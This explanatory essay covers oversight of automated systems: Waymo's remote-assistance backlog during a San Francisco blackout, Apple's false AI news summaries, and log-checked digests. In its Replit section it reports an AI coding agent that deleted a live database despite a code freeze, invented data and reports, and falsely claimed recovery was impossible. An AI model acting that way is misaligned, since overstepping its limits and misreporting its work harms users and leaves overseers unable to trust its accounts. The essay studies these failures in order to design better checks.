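When a Waymo car's software is uncertain about something, it sends a request, and an available remote staff member with the right training answers it and moves on to the next car. The staff don't watch particular cars, and they don't normally drive them. Questions range from whether the last passenger left a mess to how to get around an obstacle. The software treats the answer as advice and can reject it. In 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work, which the industry calls remote assistance. Waymo wrote to him that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" and that the software usually settles the question itself before an answer comes.

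The letter describes one exception to the rule against remote driving. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, specially trained staff can move it onto the shoulder at 2 mph. By February 2026, they had used this tool only in training.

Human advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information.

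Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for every 43 cars, which can be enough when few cars need help at once. Nobody outside the company can check whether it was enough, because Waymo and the other six companies all refused to tell Markey how often their cars send requests for help.

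### The evening of December 20

The public record comes mainly from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. Waymo (2026) filed one. The other, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), draws on the city's emergency, fire and transit records. Smart Cities Dive reports the outage times given by the electricity company PG&E.

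| Time | Event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The large outage begins | PG&E |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | City |
| about 3:00 | The outage peaks at about 130,000 customers | PG&E |
| about 5:00 | Requests to remote staff begin to rise far above normal | Waymo |
| 5:28 | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance | City |
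| 5:43 | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later, a dispatcher is still on hold | City |
| about 5:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 | Reports of incidents with driverless cars peak | City |

The city's records, which are independent of Waymo's account, list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stuck car delayed a transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city warns that it can't easily separate the problems caused by the cars from those caused by the outage, and that its staff had more urgent work than reporting incidents with driverless cars.

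Other figures come only from Waymo. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the outage, states that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company declined to tell the commission at a January 9 conference how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. Three weeks later, it reported that 829 of its cars had spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

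This total is the number of stops, about two per car. The commission's definition covers only stops in which the car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo objects that its total probably includes cars that were just stuck in traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving off by itself. Staff had to retrieve the car in the rest, which numbered 63 according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city had documented at least four such incidents.

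Waymo has not published the most useful figure, which is how long its cars waited for answers. At a city hearing in March 2026, it also declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Waymo's explanation is plausible but incomplete. The 7,000 crossings averaged about 24 a minute between the start of the outage and the suspension of service. At a steady rate, a dozen people could have kept up even if every crossing had needed a 30-second confirmation (an invented figure). So the requests must have bunched together, taken much longer than usual, or gone to a small group of qualified staff. Cars that never got across and cars with other problems also sent requests. Waymo hasn't said why the surge began two hours after the outage peaked. The sun set just before 5 p.m., which may have made unlit junctions harder for the software to assess.

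Mobile network failures may also have contributed to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and that experts suspected the cars had lost contact with the remote staff. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests. Many cars must have had a connection for a backlog to form, but weak signals could still have slowed the answers or cut off some of the cars. Nobody has published the connection records that would settle this.

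### How a small excess becomes a long wait

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. If 100 requests a minute arrive for half an hour, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and 600 cars are waiting at the end. The last car in the queue waits 7.5 minutes before anyone starts on its request. If requests then fall to 20 a minute, the queue shrinks by 60 a minute and takes ten minutes to clear.

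In general, if a requests arrive each minute and staff answer s, then after t minutes:

queue = (a − s) × t

wait for a new request = (a − s) × t / s

In the example, requests made after the first eight minutes would wait at least two minutes, which is the commission's threshold. That is about 2,200 of the 3,000 requests in that half hour, although demand was only 25% above what the staff could handle.

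The same staffing could have looked generous the day before the power cut. Suppose the fleet has 2,000 cars and each normally sends a request every 50 minutes. The staff, who can handle 80 requests a minute, would receive 40 and be idle half the time. If the cars send their requests independently, the number would exceed 80 in a minute about once in 200 years. A manager with five years of data might reasonably conclude that the company employed too many people.

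When the power goes out, each car meets a dark signal every two minutes and requests confirmation at one in ten of them, or once every 20 minutes. The fleet then produces 100 requests a minute. The manager's calculation fails because the requests no longer arrive independently, and five years of ordinary days would not have revealed this problem. Alarm floods in control rooms can start the same way, but a backlog of confirmation requests leaves cars waiting in the street.

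Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, and from projections of trips and mileage. It says that requests per mile are falling and that staffing will change accordingly. This makes sense for ordinary demand, but it could leave fewer people per car when a shared cause, such as a power cut, affects all the cars at once.

A real queue would grow less steadily than the one in the example. A waiting car sends no new requests about other junctions, which slows the growth, but it can block the cars behind it, which may then need help. If one in ten waiting cars caused another request each minute, a queue of 200 would add 20 requests a minute and double the rate of growth. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stuck robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests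 can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. He has seen this problem in the wider industry but had no inside evidence about Waymo.

### What a car should do when no answer comes

Waymo's cars appear to have had a better fallback for a lost connection than for a slow answer. A car that loses contact with the remote staff can drive on until it finds a suitable place to pull over. But Waymo states that cars with a pending request at a dark signal "wait until their requests are addressed". A connected car with 600 others ahead of it in the queue could therefore obstruct traffic more than a car with no connection.

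Stopping is sensible for one car on a quiet street, because other drivers can go around it. As more cars stop, the harm grows faster than their number. Suppose stopped cars block each lane of a two-lane, one-way street 10% of the time, independently of each other. Both lanes are then blocked 1% of the time. If each lane is blocked 50% of the time, the street is closed 25% of the time, so five times as much blocking closes it 25 times as often. An individual car's software would not detect this, because each car is making the same cautious choice that was harmless before the power cut.

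Smith thinks the industry's definition of a safe stop is too loose. Engineers use "minimal risk condition" for the stable state that a driverless car should reach when it can't continue its trip, and he wants a minimum standard for what qualifies. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, he argues, it arguably shouldn't be classed as able to operate without a human.

Pulling over is usually better than waiting in the lane. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, requires its vehicles to stay safe if remote staff fail to respond for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway. A freeway normally has a shoulder, but a taxi at a crowded city junction may have to cross it before finding a space to stop.

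The remaining option is for the car to proceed without confirmation. Waymo's software already treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and the cars were only asking for confirmation. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argues in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) that the cars could have cleared the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without it. He is probably right about many junctions, but a human check was most valuable at the busiest ones. One passenger told Fortune (2025) that his car had kept moving in a quieter area, even with people crossing the street, and stopped only at a "very dense intersection" a minute from his destination.

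A reasonable timeout action would therefore depend on the question. At a dark signal, a car that has waited 30 seconds could cross if its own software has high confidence and the way is clear. Otherwise, it could move out of the lane if possible. If the software cannot tell whether a school bus is letting children off, the car should keep waiting. In either case, the car should send its request early enough to avoid stopping in the middle of the junction.

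### Shortening the queue

The table applies several remedies to the invented example of 40 staff and 100 requests a minute for half an hour.

| Change | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Longest wait for an answer to begin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| Cars send a quarter fewer requests | almost none | under a minute |
| Software reuses earlier answers for half the requests | almost none | under a minute |
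| Staff answer the most harmful 5% first | 600 | under a minute for those, about 7.6 minutes for the rest |
| 20 reserve staff join after 20 minutes | 200 | 4 minutes |
| After 5 minutes, a fleet-wide instruction cuts requests to 20 a minute | almost none | 1.25 minutes |

Sending fewer requests works so well because the queue disappears as soon as demand falls below capacity. Waymo introduced the confirmations during its early deployment, "out of an abundance of caution", and said after the outage that it was refining them. How much safety Waymo gives up by dropping some confirmations depends on how often staff used to tell a car not to go. Waymo declined to tell Markey what share of requests led to a change in the car's plan. A very low share could partly reflect approval fatigue, as with permission prompts.

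When requests with the same cause are grouped, staff can answer once for many cars. If 60 junctions are dark, 40 people can confirm all of them in less than a minute, however many cars are waiting. Grouping works only for information that all the cars can use, such as a signal being dark. It does not help when a pedestrian has just stepped off the curb, because that matters to one car for a few seconds.

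Waymo can now send a fleet-wide instruction that marks a region as blacked out, so that cars there have less need to ask about dark signals. Chinmay Jain, its director of product management, told the March hearing that such cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Of Waymo's changes, this one deals most directly with the cause of the backlog. It depends on someone marking the right area quickly and on the cars receiving the message. A mistake in the instruction affects every car in the region, whereas a remote worker's mistake usually affects one.

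Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. In the example, an alert after three minutes would reach managers when 60 cars were waiting instead of 600. The alert is based on requests from the whole fleet, so it can detect a change that a worker answering one car at a time would find hard to notice.

Answering requests in order of harm would have mattered most to the patient waiting for the ambulance, though it doesn't shorten the queue. But it is hard to tell which car is causing the harm. A car's request may not show that an ambulance is stuck three vehicles behind it, but the ambulance crew knows. On December 20, the surge in requests also delayed answers on the emergency hotline, so the people with the best information about harm had to wait too. A hotline needs its own staff, who don't answer routine requests. Smith adds that a car may be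 unable to move until the one in front does, so the software has to track which cars are blocking which.

The hotline had already failed on June 8, 2025, when San Francisco dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. In December, Mayor Daniel Lurie again texted the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car blocking a fire truck. She acknowledged his first reports with a thumbs-up emoji but said nothing about the cars. At 8:24 p.m. she wrote that her teams had cleared the locations before 7 and had said they would inform him. At the March hearing, Waymo's Sam Cooper conceded that the company "did not perform well" in answering emergency workers, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The company told the city's supervisors that it had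 given hotline staff more training and created a kind of triage system for urgent problems.

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US car-safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. "This is not an edge case," she told Axios, because California loses power all the time. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can add people, transfer requests between centers or reduce the number of available taxis. Reserves help most when they start quickly. In the example, 400 cars are already waiting when the extra staff log on. A surge of 400 requests a minute would need 200 people, most of whom would have nothing to do in a normal month.

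Taking cars off the road reduces the number of confirmation requests without anyone having to answer them. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, told Fortune that the jams looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo maintains that its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals in the first hours, but it took nearly an hour to suspend service after the surge in requests began. Suspension also takes time to have an effect, because cars already on the road have to park or return past the same dark signals. The city received most of its reports after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

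Both experts want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* quotes Koopman's view that regulators should now demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. The city has similarly asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's new rules to address. The way requests grow with fleet size supports the experts' position. Twice as many cars in the same blackout send about twice as many requests, so a company that has coped with 300 cars has not shown that it can cope with 3,000.

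### Later disruptions

Later events tested Waymo's emergency planning more than its new handling of dark signals. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. A car waiting for help can therefore lose power and need a tow truck to move it.

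On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. A Waymo spokesperson said the company had monitored the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo suspended service shortly after 11 a.m., but at least five cars still got stuck. One passenger said remote staff took half an hour to move her car into the right-hand lane. Telling cars to proceed could also be dangerous in a flood. In May, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some drove into flooded roads in Texas.

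Five days later, with another storm forecast, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. after several days of talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Koopman had called for this early suspension, which avoids the queue of confirmation requests. But Waymo can only suspend service early if it has a forecast, which it wouldn't have for a substation fire or an earthquake.

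## Summaries and digests: Apple's news notifications and Replit's coding agent

Waymo's remote staff answer one request at a time, but people who oversee a system for days or weeks more often read summaries or digests of what it has done. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer list at 9 a.m. Its summary could falsely report that the agent archived the list. It could describe forty edits accurately and omit the deletion. Or it could report the deletion correctly at 8 a.m. the next day, an hour after the last backup expired. A better summarizer might avoid the false statement and the omission, but it could not shorten the delay.

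### False headlines under the BBC's logo

In late 2024, Apple introduced notification summaries on its newest iPhones. An AI model condensed several notifications from an app into one, which Apple said would reduce interruptions.

In December, one such summary of BBC News notifications began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the murder of the insurance executive Brian Thompson, but he had not shot himself, and the BBC had never reported that he had. According to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, the notification's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. In November, a summary of New York Times notifications had apparently included the words "Netanyahu arrested", but the article was about the International Criminal Court issuing a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Advanced Television's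 *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) reports that another summary under the BBC's logo named Luke Littler as the winner of a darts final that had not yet taken place.

In the Netanyahu error, a small change in wording, from "warrant for arrest" to "arrested", presented a possible event as one that had already happened. A summary written for an overseer could similarly change "the agent asked to delete the folder" to "the agent deleted the folder", or the reverse.

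The Mangione summary listed one false item alongside two true ones, with nothing to distinguish them. The BBC complained mainly that the false headline seemed to come from the BBC, whose audience trusts notifications published in its name. An overseer may similarly trust a summary more because it appears on the same screen as the log.

The BBC complained in December, and Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make the AI's role clearer. After further criticism, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the summaries continued for other apps, displayed in italics. Publishers can see when a summary misstates their headlines and can complain publicly, but no comparable outside party checks summaries of private messages or an agent's reports to a single user.

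Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, wanted Apple to keep the feature off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute told the BBC that companies had no systematic way to guarantee that AI models would never make things up, "apart from human oversight". But human oversight is a circular remedy when the overseer relies on the summary.

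### A warning instead of a check

Apple brought the news summaries back later in 2025 with iOS 26. Users choose which app categories to summarize. According to AppleInsider, only the news and entertainment category carries a warning, in red letters, that summarizing may change a headline's meaning and that users should verify the information. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* reports that summarized news notifications also carry a footer attributing the summary to Apple Intelligence.

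The label shows readers that the publisher did not write the words. The advice to verify the summaries is less useful. The 9to5Mac reviewer used to notice about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps. If he received 50 summaries a day and needed ten seconds to check each (both figures are invented), he would have spent almost an hour a week looking for one error. A reader who checks every summary also gains nothing from the summaries.

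The reviewer could not recall spotting any errors since the feature returned, and he found no reports of new controversies. His impression is weak evidence because he would probably have noticed only errors that sounded implausible or that he happened to check. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* had already shown odd examples from the test version. Apple may well have improved its model, but it has disclosed little about what changed.

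### Replit's agent and the deleted database

Replit is an online service where users describe the software they want in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, spent more than a week building an app with it. The agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant that it was to change nothing without his permission.

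Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". According to SaaStr, 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company records were lost. At the time, Replit apps used a single database for both development and live data, so the agent could reach real records while working on unfinished code. Lemkin had not realized this. He had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes, but his chat messages could not block its commands.

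Lemkin already distrusted what the agent told him. Just before he discovered the deletion, he complained that the agent kept "covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports" and had misreported the result of a software test, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025).

When Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during the freeze, it confirmed that it had. It then told him that Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier state, could not restore the data because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

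The false report about recovery could have done more damage than the deletion. An overseer who believes that the data is gone may start again with an empty database, or let the last recoverable copy expire. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, wrote that the agent's claim "nearly prevented data recovery". Replit's quick-start guide said that rollbacks included database changes, according to The Stack, but SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks. If so, the agent may have given a plausible answer that it could not check, rather than lying as Lemkin alleged, but the answer was just as misleading.

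Replit responded within days. It began giving each app separate development and live databases, made restoring easier and gave the agent access to the documentation. It also announced a mode for discussing plans without changing anything. NDTV reported that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and the published app uses a separate one.

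Separating the databases was the most valuable of these changes because it does not depend on the agent obeying instructions or reporting honestly. Planning mode lets users talk to the agent without risking their code, but SaaStr points out that it doesn't seem to enforce a freeze while the agent is building.

Later summaries of the case introduced new errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry labelled "AI generated" in a database of AI incidents, refers to "permanent data loss", although the rollback had worked. It also states that the agent invented data to cover up the deletion. The Register describes the invented data as an earlier problem, so the entry seems to have merged two complaints. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* also describes the deletion as happening without a rollback.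 A reader who saw only these summaries would not learn that the rollback had worked, which is the most useful fact about the case.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

An agent that reports on its own work can repeat its errors in the report. If it mistakes the live database for a test copy, it deletes the live database and then reports that it has cleared the test copy. The report is false even though it matches the information the agent acted on.

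An agent's confessions have the same weakness as its denials. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Replit's agent admitted to a "catastrophic error in judgment", said it had "panicked", and rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked for a score. A language model can produce a plausible motive for an action without any record of what caused it. Lemkin had also already described the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze in his question, so the agent could agree with him without checking anything. The agent also claimed, falsely, to have destroyed every version of the database. The deletion itself is well established because Replit confirmed it.

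Lemkin drew a similar lesson. He told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's account instead of relying on it.

A report of success is useful only to the extent that the agent would have written something else after a failure. Suppose an agent fails at 5% of its tasks and reports success after 99% of the tasks it completes, but also after 60% of those it fails (all figures in this example are invented). The chance that a task failed despite a report of success is then:

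P(failed | reported success) = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1%

The overseer started with an estimated 5% chance that the task had failed and has learned very little. If a separate test passed 5% of failed tasks and 99% of completed ones, a pass would reduce the chance of failure to about 0.3%. Asking the agent whether it is sure would help very little, because its second answer would probably depend on the same mistaken information as its first.

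### What an independent log adds

An independent action log is a record made by the software that carries out an agent's commands, so it includes an action whether or not the agent mentions it. When an agent tells a database to delete a table, for example, the database server can record the time, the account, the exact command and the number of rows removed. The server then sends the entry to storage that the agent's account cannot change.

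Such a log would have shown Lemkin what the agent deleted and when, but not whether he could get the data back. For that he needed a list of the saved versions, which should also come from the system that stores them. Replit saves snapshots of a project, called checkpoints. According to Replit's documentation, users can open a complete timeline of checkpoints and start a rollback from there, so they don't need to ask the agent whether recovery is possible.

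SaaStr wants companies to log every action an agent takes and to verify separately anything it reports about backups. Both are sensible, but logs have limits. They record commands without their purpose, so a permitted deletion and a disastrous one can look identical. A single entry for running a script may represent hundreds of changes that the log doesn't list. An agent with administrator rights may also be able to edit or switch off the log, in which case the log is no longer independent of the agent.

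Logs are also long, and an overseer who had to read every entry would soon start skimming. People therefore still need summaries, which they can check against an independent log.

### What summaries leave out

A summary can mislead even when every statement in it comes from the original. Suppose a log records that an agent restored four of five tables and that the fifth had no backup. The summary "Restored tables from backup" leaves out the table that wasn't restored, which the overseer needs to know about.

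Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured this type of error. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the texts supported. Dropping a limiting detail is a typical way to produce such a conclusion, as when a finding about one group of patients becomes a finding about patients in general.

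Most of the models overgeneralized even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, so overseers can't assume the next version will fix the problem.

Those percentages don't transfer directly to action logs. Scientific papers contain many qualifications that a summary can drop, while a log entry like "deleted 1,206 rows" contains fewer. Companies have also since replaced the models in the study. But the result suggests that adding "be accurate" to a summarizer's instructions is a poor safeguard. Peters and Chin-Yee propose testing models specifically for overgeneralization and lowering their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words.

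Summaries can also omit information in a pattern that nobody chose. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) examined the model behind Apple's summaries using 200 artificial news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of cases when the character was white, 64% when the character was Black and more than 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian. Leaving ethnicity out may often be right, but the model applied different standards to different people, and a reader could not have detected this from any one summary.

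The same group also tested summaries of ambiguous text. In 70,000 scenarios where a pronoun could refer to people in different jobs, 77% of the summaries assigned it to one of them, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In another 900 ambiguous scenarios, the model invented an association 15% of the time. The group wrote its scenarios to be ambiguous and, as The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains, accessed the model through Apple's developer tools. Errors in everyday notifications are presumably rarer. Even so, an overseer needs to know when a log doesn't make clear which program caused a fault. If the summary names one program anyway, the overseer has no apparent reason to investigate.

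Omission also affects the decisions of people who oversee agents. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment with permission prompts, volunteers approved more unsafe requests after a short description than after a full log, but a prompt that stated the combined effect of the agent's steps did at least as well as the log. A summary can therefore serve an overseer as well as a log if it contains the right facts, but it is hard to ensure that every summary does. If a digest includes each serious event with 95% probability, and there are 20 such events a year, the chance of omitting at least one is 64%.

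### What a digest delays

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people to spend two weeks receiving phone notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day or not at all. People who got three batches a day felt more attentive, productive and in control of their phones, and were in a better mood, than those who received notifications as usual. People who received none gained little and became more anxious about missing something.

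This is decent evidence for batching routine messages. But participants rated their own attention and mood, and the experiment did not test how well people respond to urgent problems. Most people can leave a friend's message for a few hours, whereas an autonomous system may keep acting during that time.

If events are equally likely at any time and a digest goes out every T hours, it reports an event T/2 hours late on average and at most T hours late. A daily digest therefore delays news by 12 hours on average and by up to 24. With three evenly spaced digests a day, the average delay is four hours and the maximum is eight.

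Whether that matters depends on how long the action can be reversed. If this period is w hours, with w less than T, the digest reports a fraction w/T of events in time to reverse them. The table assumes that the overseer reads each digest and acts immediately.

| Time available to reverse the action | Reported in time by a daily digest | By three digests a day | By an hourly digest |
|---|---|---|---|
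| 1 hour | 4% | 12.5% | 100% |
| 6 hours | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Overseers rarely read a digest the moment it arrives. If they read the daily digest two hours after it arrives, they learn in time about only 17% of the events with a six-hour limit. With the same delay, they would read any digest, even an hourly one, too late to reverse an action that can be undone for only one hour.

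A daily digest that someone reads within two hours suits only actions that remain reversible for at least 26 hours, plus the time needed to repair them. Renaming files usually qualifies, but sending a payment to the wrong account or an email to a customer does not. Deleting a record usually qualifies too if the system keeps a copy for a week, though with a weekly digest the copy could expire by the time the digest arrives.

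The calculation treats events separately, but autonomous systems often repeat their mistakes. An agent that makes the same error every ten minutes can make it 144 times before the next daily digest. Repairing all 144 might take a week, even if each error is reversible on its own.

### A digest that can be checked

The safest way to report irreversible actions is to give them fixed fields that ordinary software fills in from the log. A digest for a coding agent could always show how many records it deleted, payments it made, messages it sent outside the company and permissions it changed. The fields appear even when the count is zero, because "Records deleted: 0" is a definite claim that someone can prove wrong. If a language model selects what to mention instead, a digest that mentions no deletions could mean that there were none or that the model left them out.

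The counts should also agree with the log and with the state of the system. The following invented digest covers one day's work on a customer database:

| | Agent's report | Log or direct count |
|---|---|---|
| Records at the start of the day | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Added | 35 | 35 |
| Deleted | 0 | 120 |
| Records at the end of the day | 2,435 | 2,315 |

The agent's figures are consistent with each other, so the overseer would probably accept them. A program that compares them with the right-hand column immediately finds the 120 missing records and can raise an alert before anyone reads the digest. Using the log's figures in the digest would avoid the false total, but comparing both sets also shows that the agent's reports are unreliable.

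If an agent replaced 1,206 real records with 1,206 invented ones, a count would not reveal the change. Lemkin also complained that Replit's agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The program therefore needs to compare the contents as well as the totals, for example by checking a random sample of records against yesterday's backup.

Where a digest needs ordinary language, each statement should link to the log entries behind it. Apple's advice to verify is general, but with these links an overseer can check a statement in seconds. Checking a random sample each day would soon reveal a summarizer that was often wrong, though it would usually miss a single serious error. If 5% of the statements are wrong, checking ten a day gives a 40% chance of finding an error on any given day and a 92% chance over five days.

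Urgent items don't belong in the digest. How long an action can be reversed is a better test of urgency than how alarming it sounds. If that time is shorter than the longest wait for the digest plus the usual reading time, the event needs its own alert. A fixed rule should decide this so that a summarizer can't downgrade the event. An action that nobody can reverse, such as a payment that can't be recalled, needs approval or a limit beforehand, because even an immediate alert comes too late. Each alert should also show the original log entry, because the overseer will have little time to discover a wrong paraphrase. If the rule sends dozens of alerts a day, it is usually better to make more actions reversible, by keeping deleted files for longer or holding outgoing payments for an hour, so that those events can go back into the digest.

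The digest should arrive even on days when nothing needs attention, with a line confirming that. Otherwise it could fail without anyone noticing, as GitLab's backup emails did. A bare "nothing to report" is not enough, because the program that writes the digest would produce the same message if it had lost its connection to the log. "412 actions checked, none irreversible, last log entry at 11:58 p.m." is more useful, because an overseer who knows the agent was busy all day would immediately question a count of zero.
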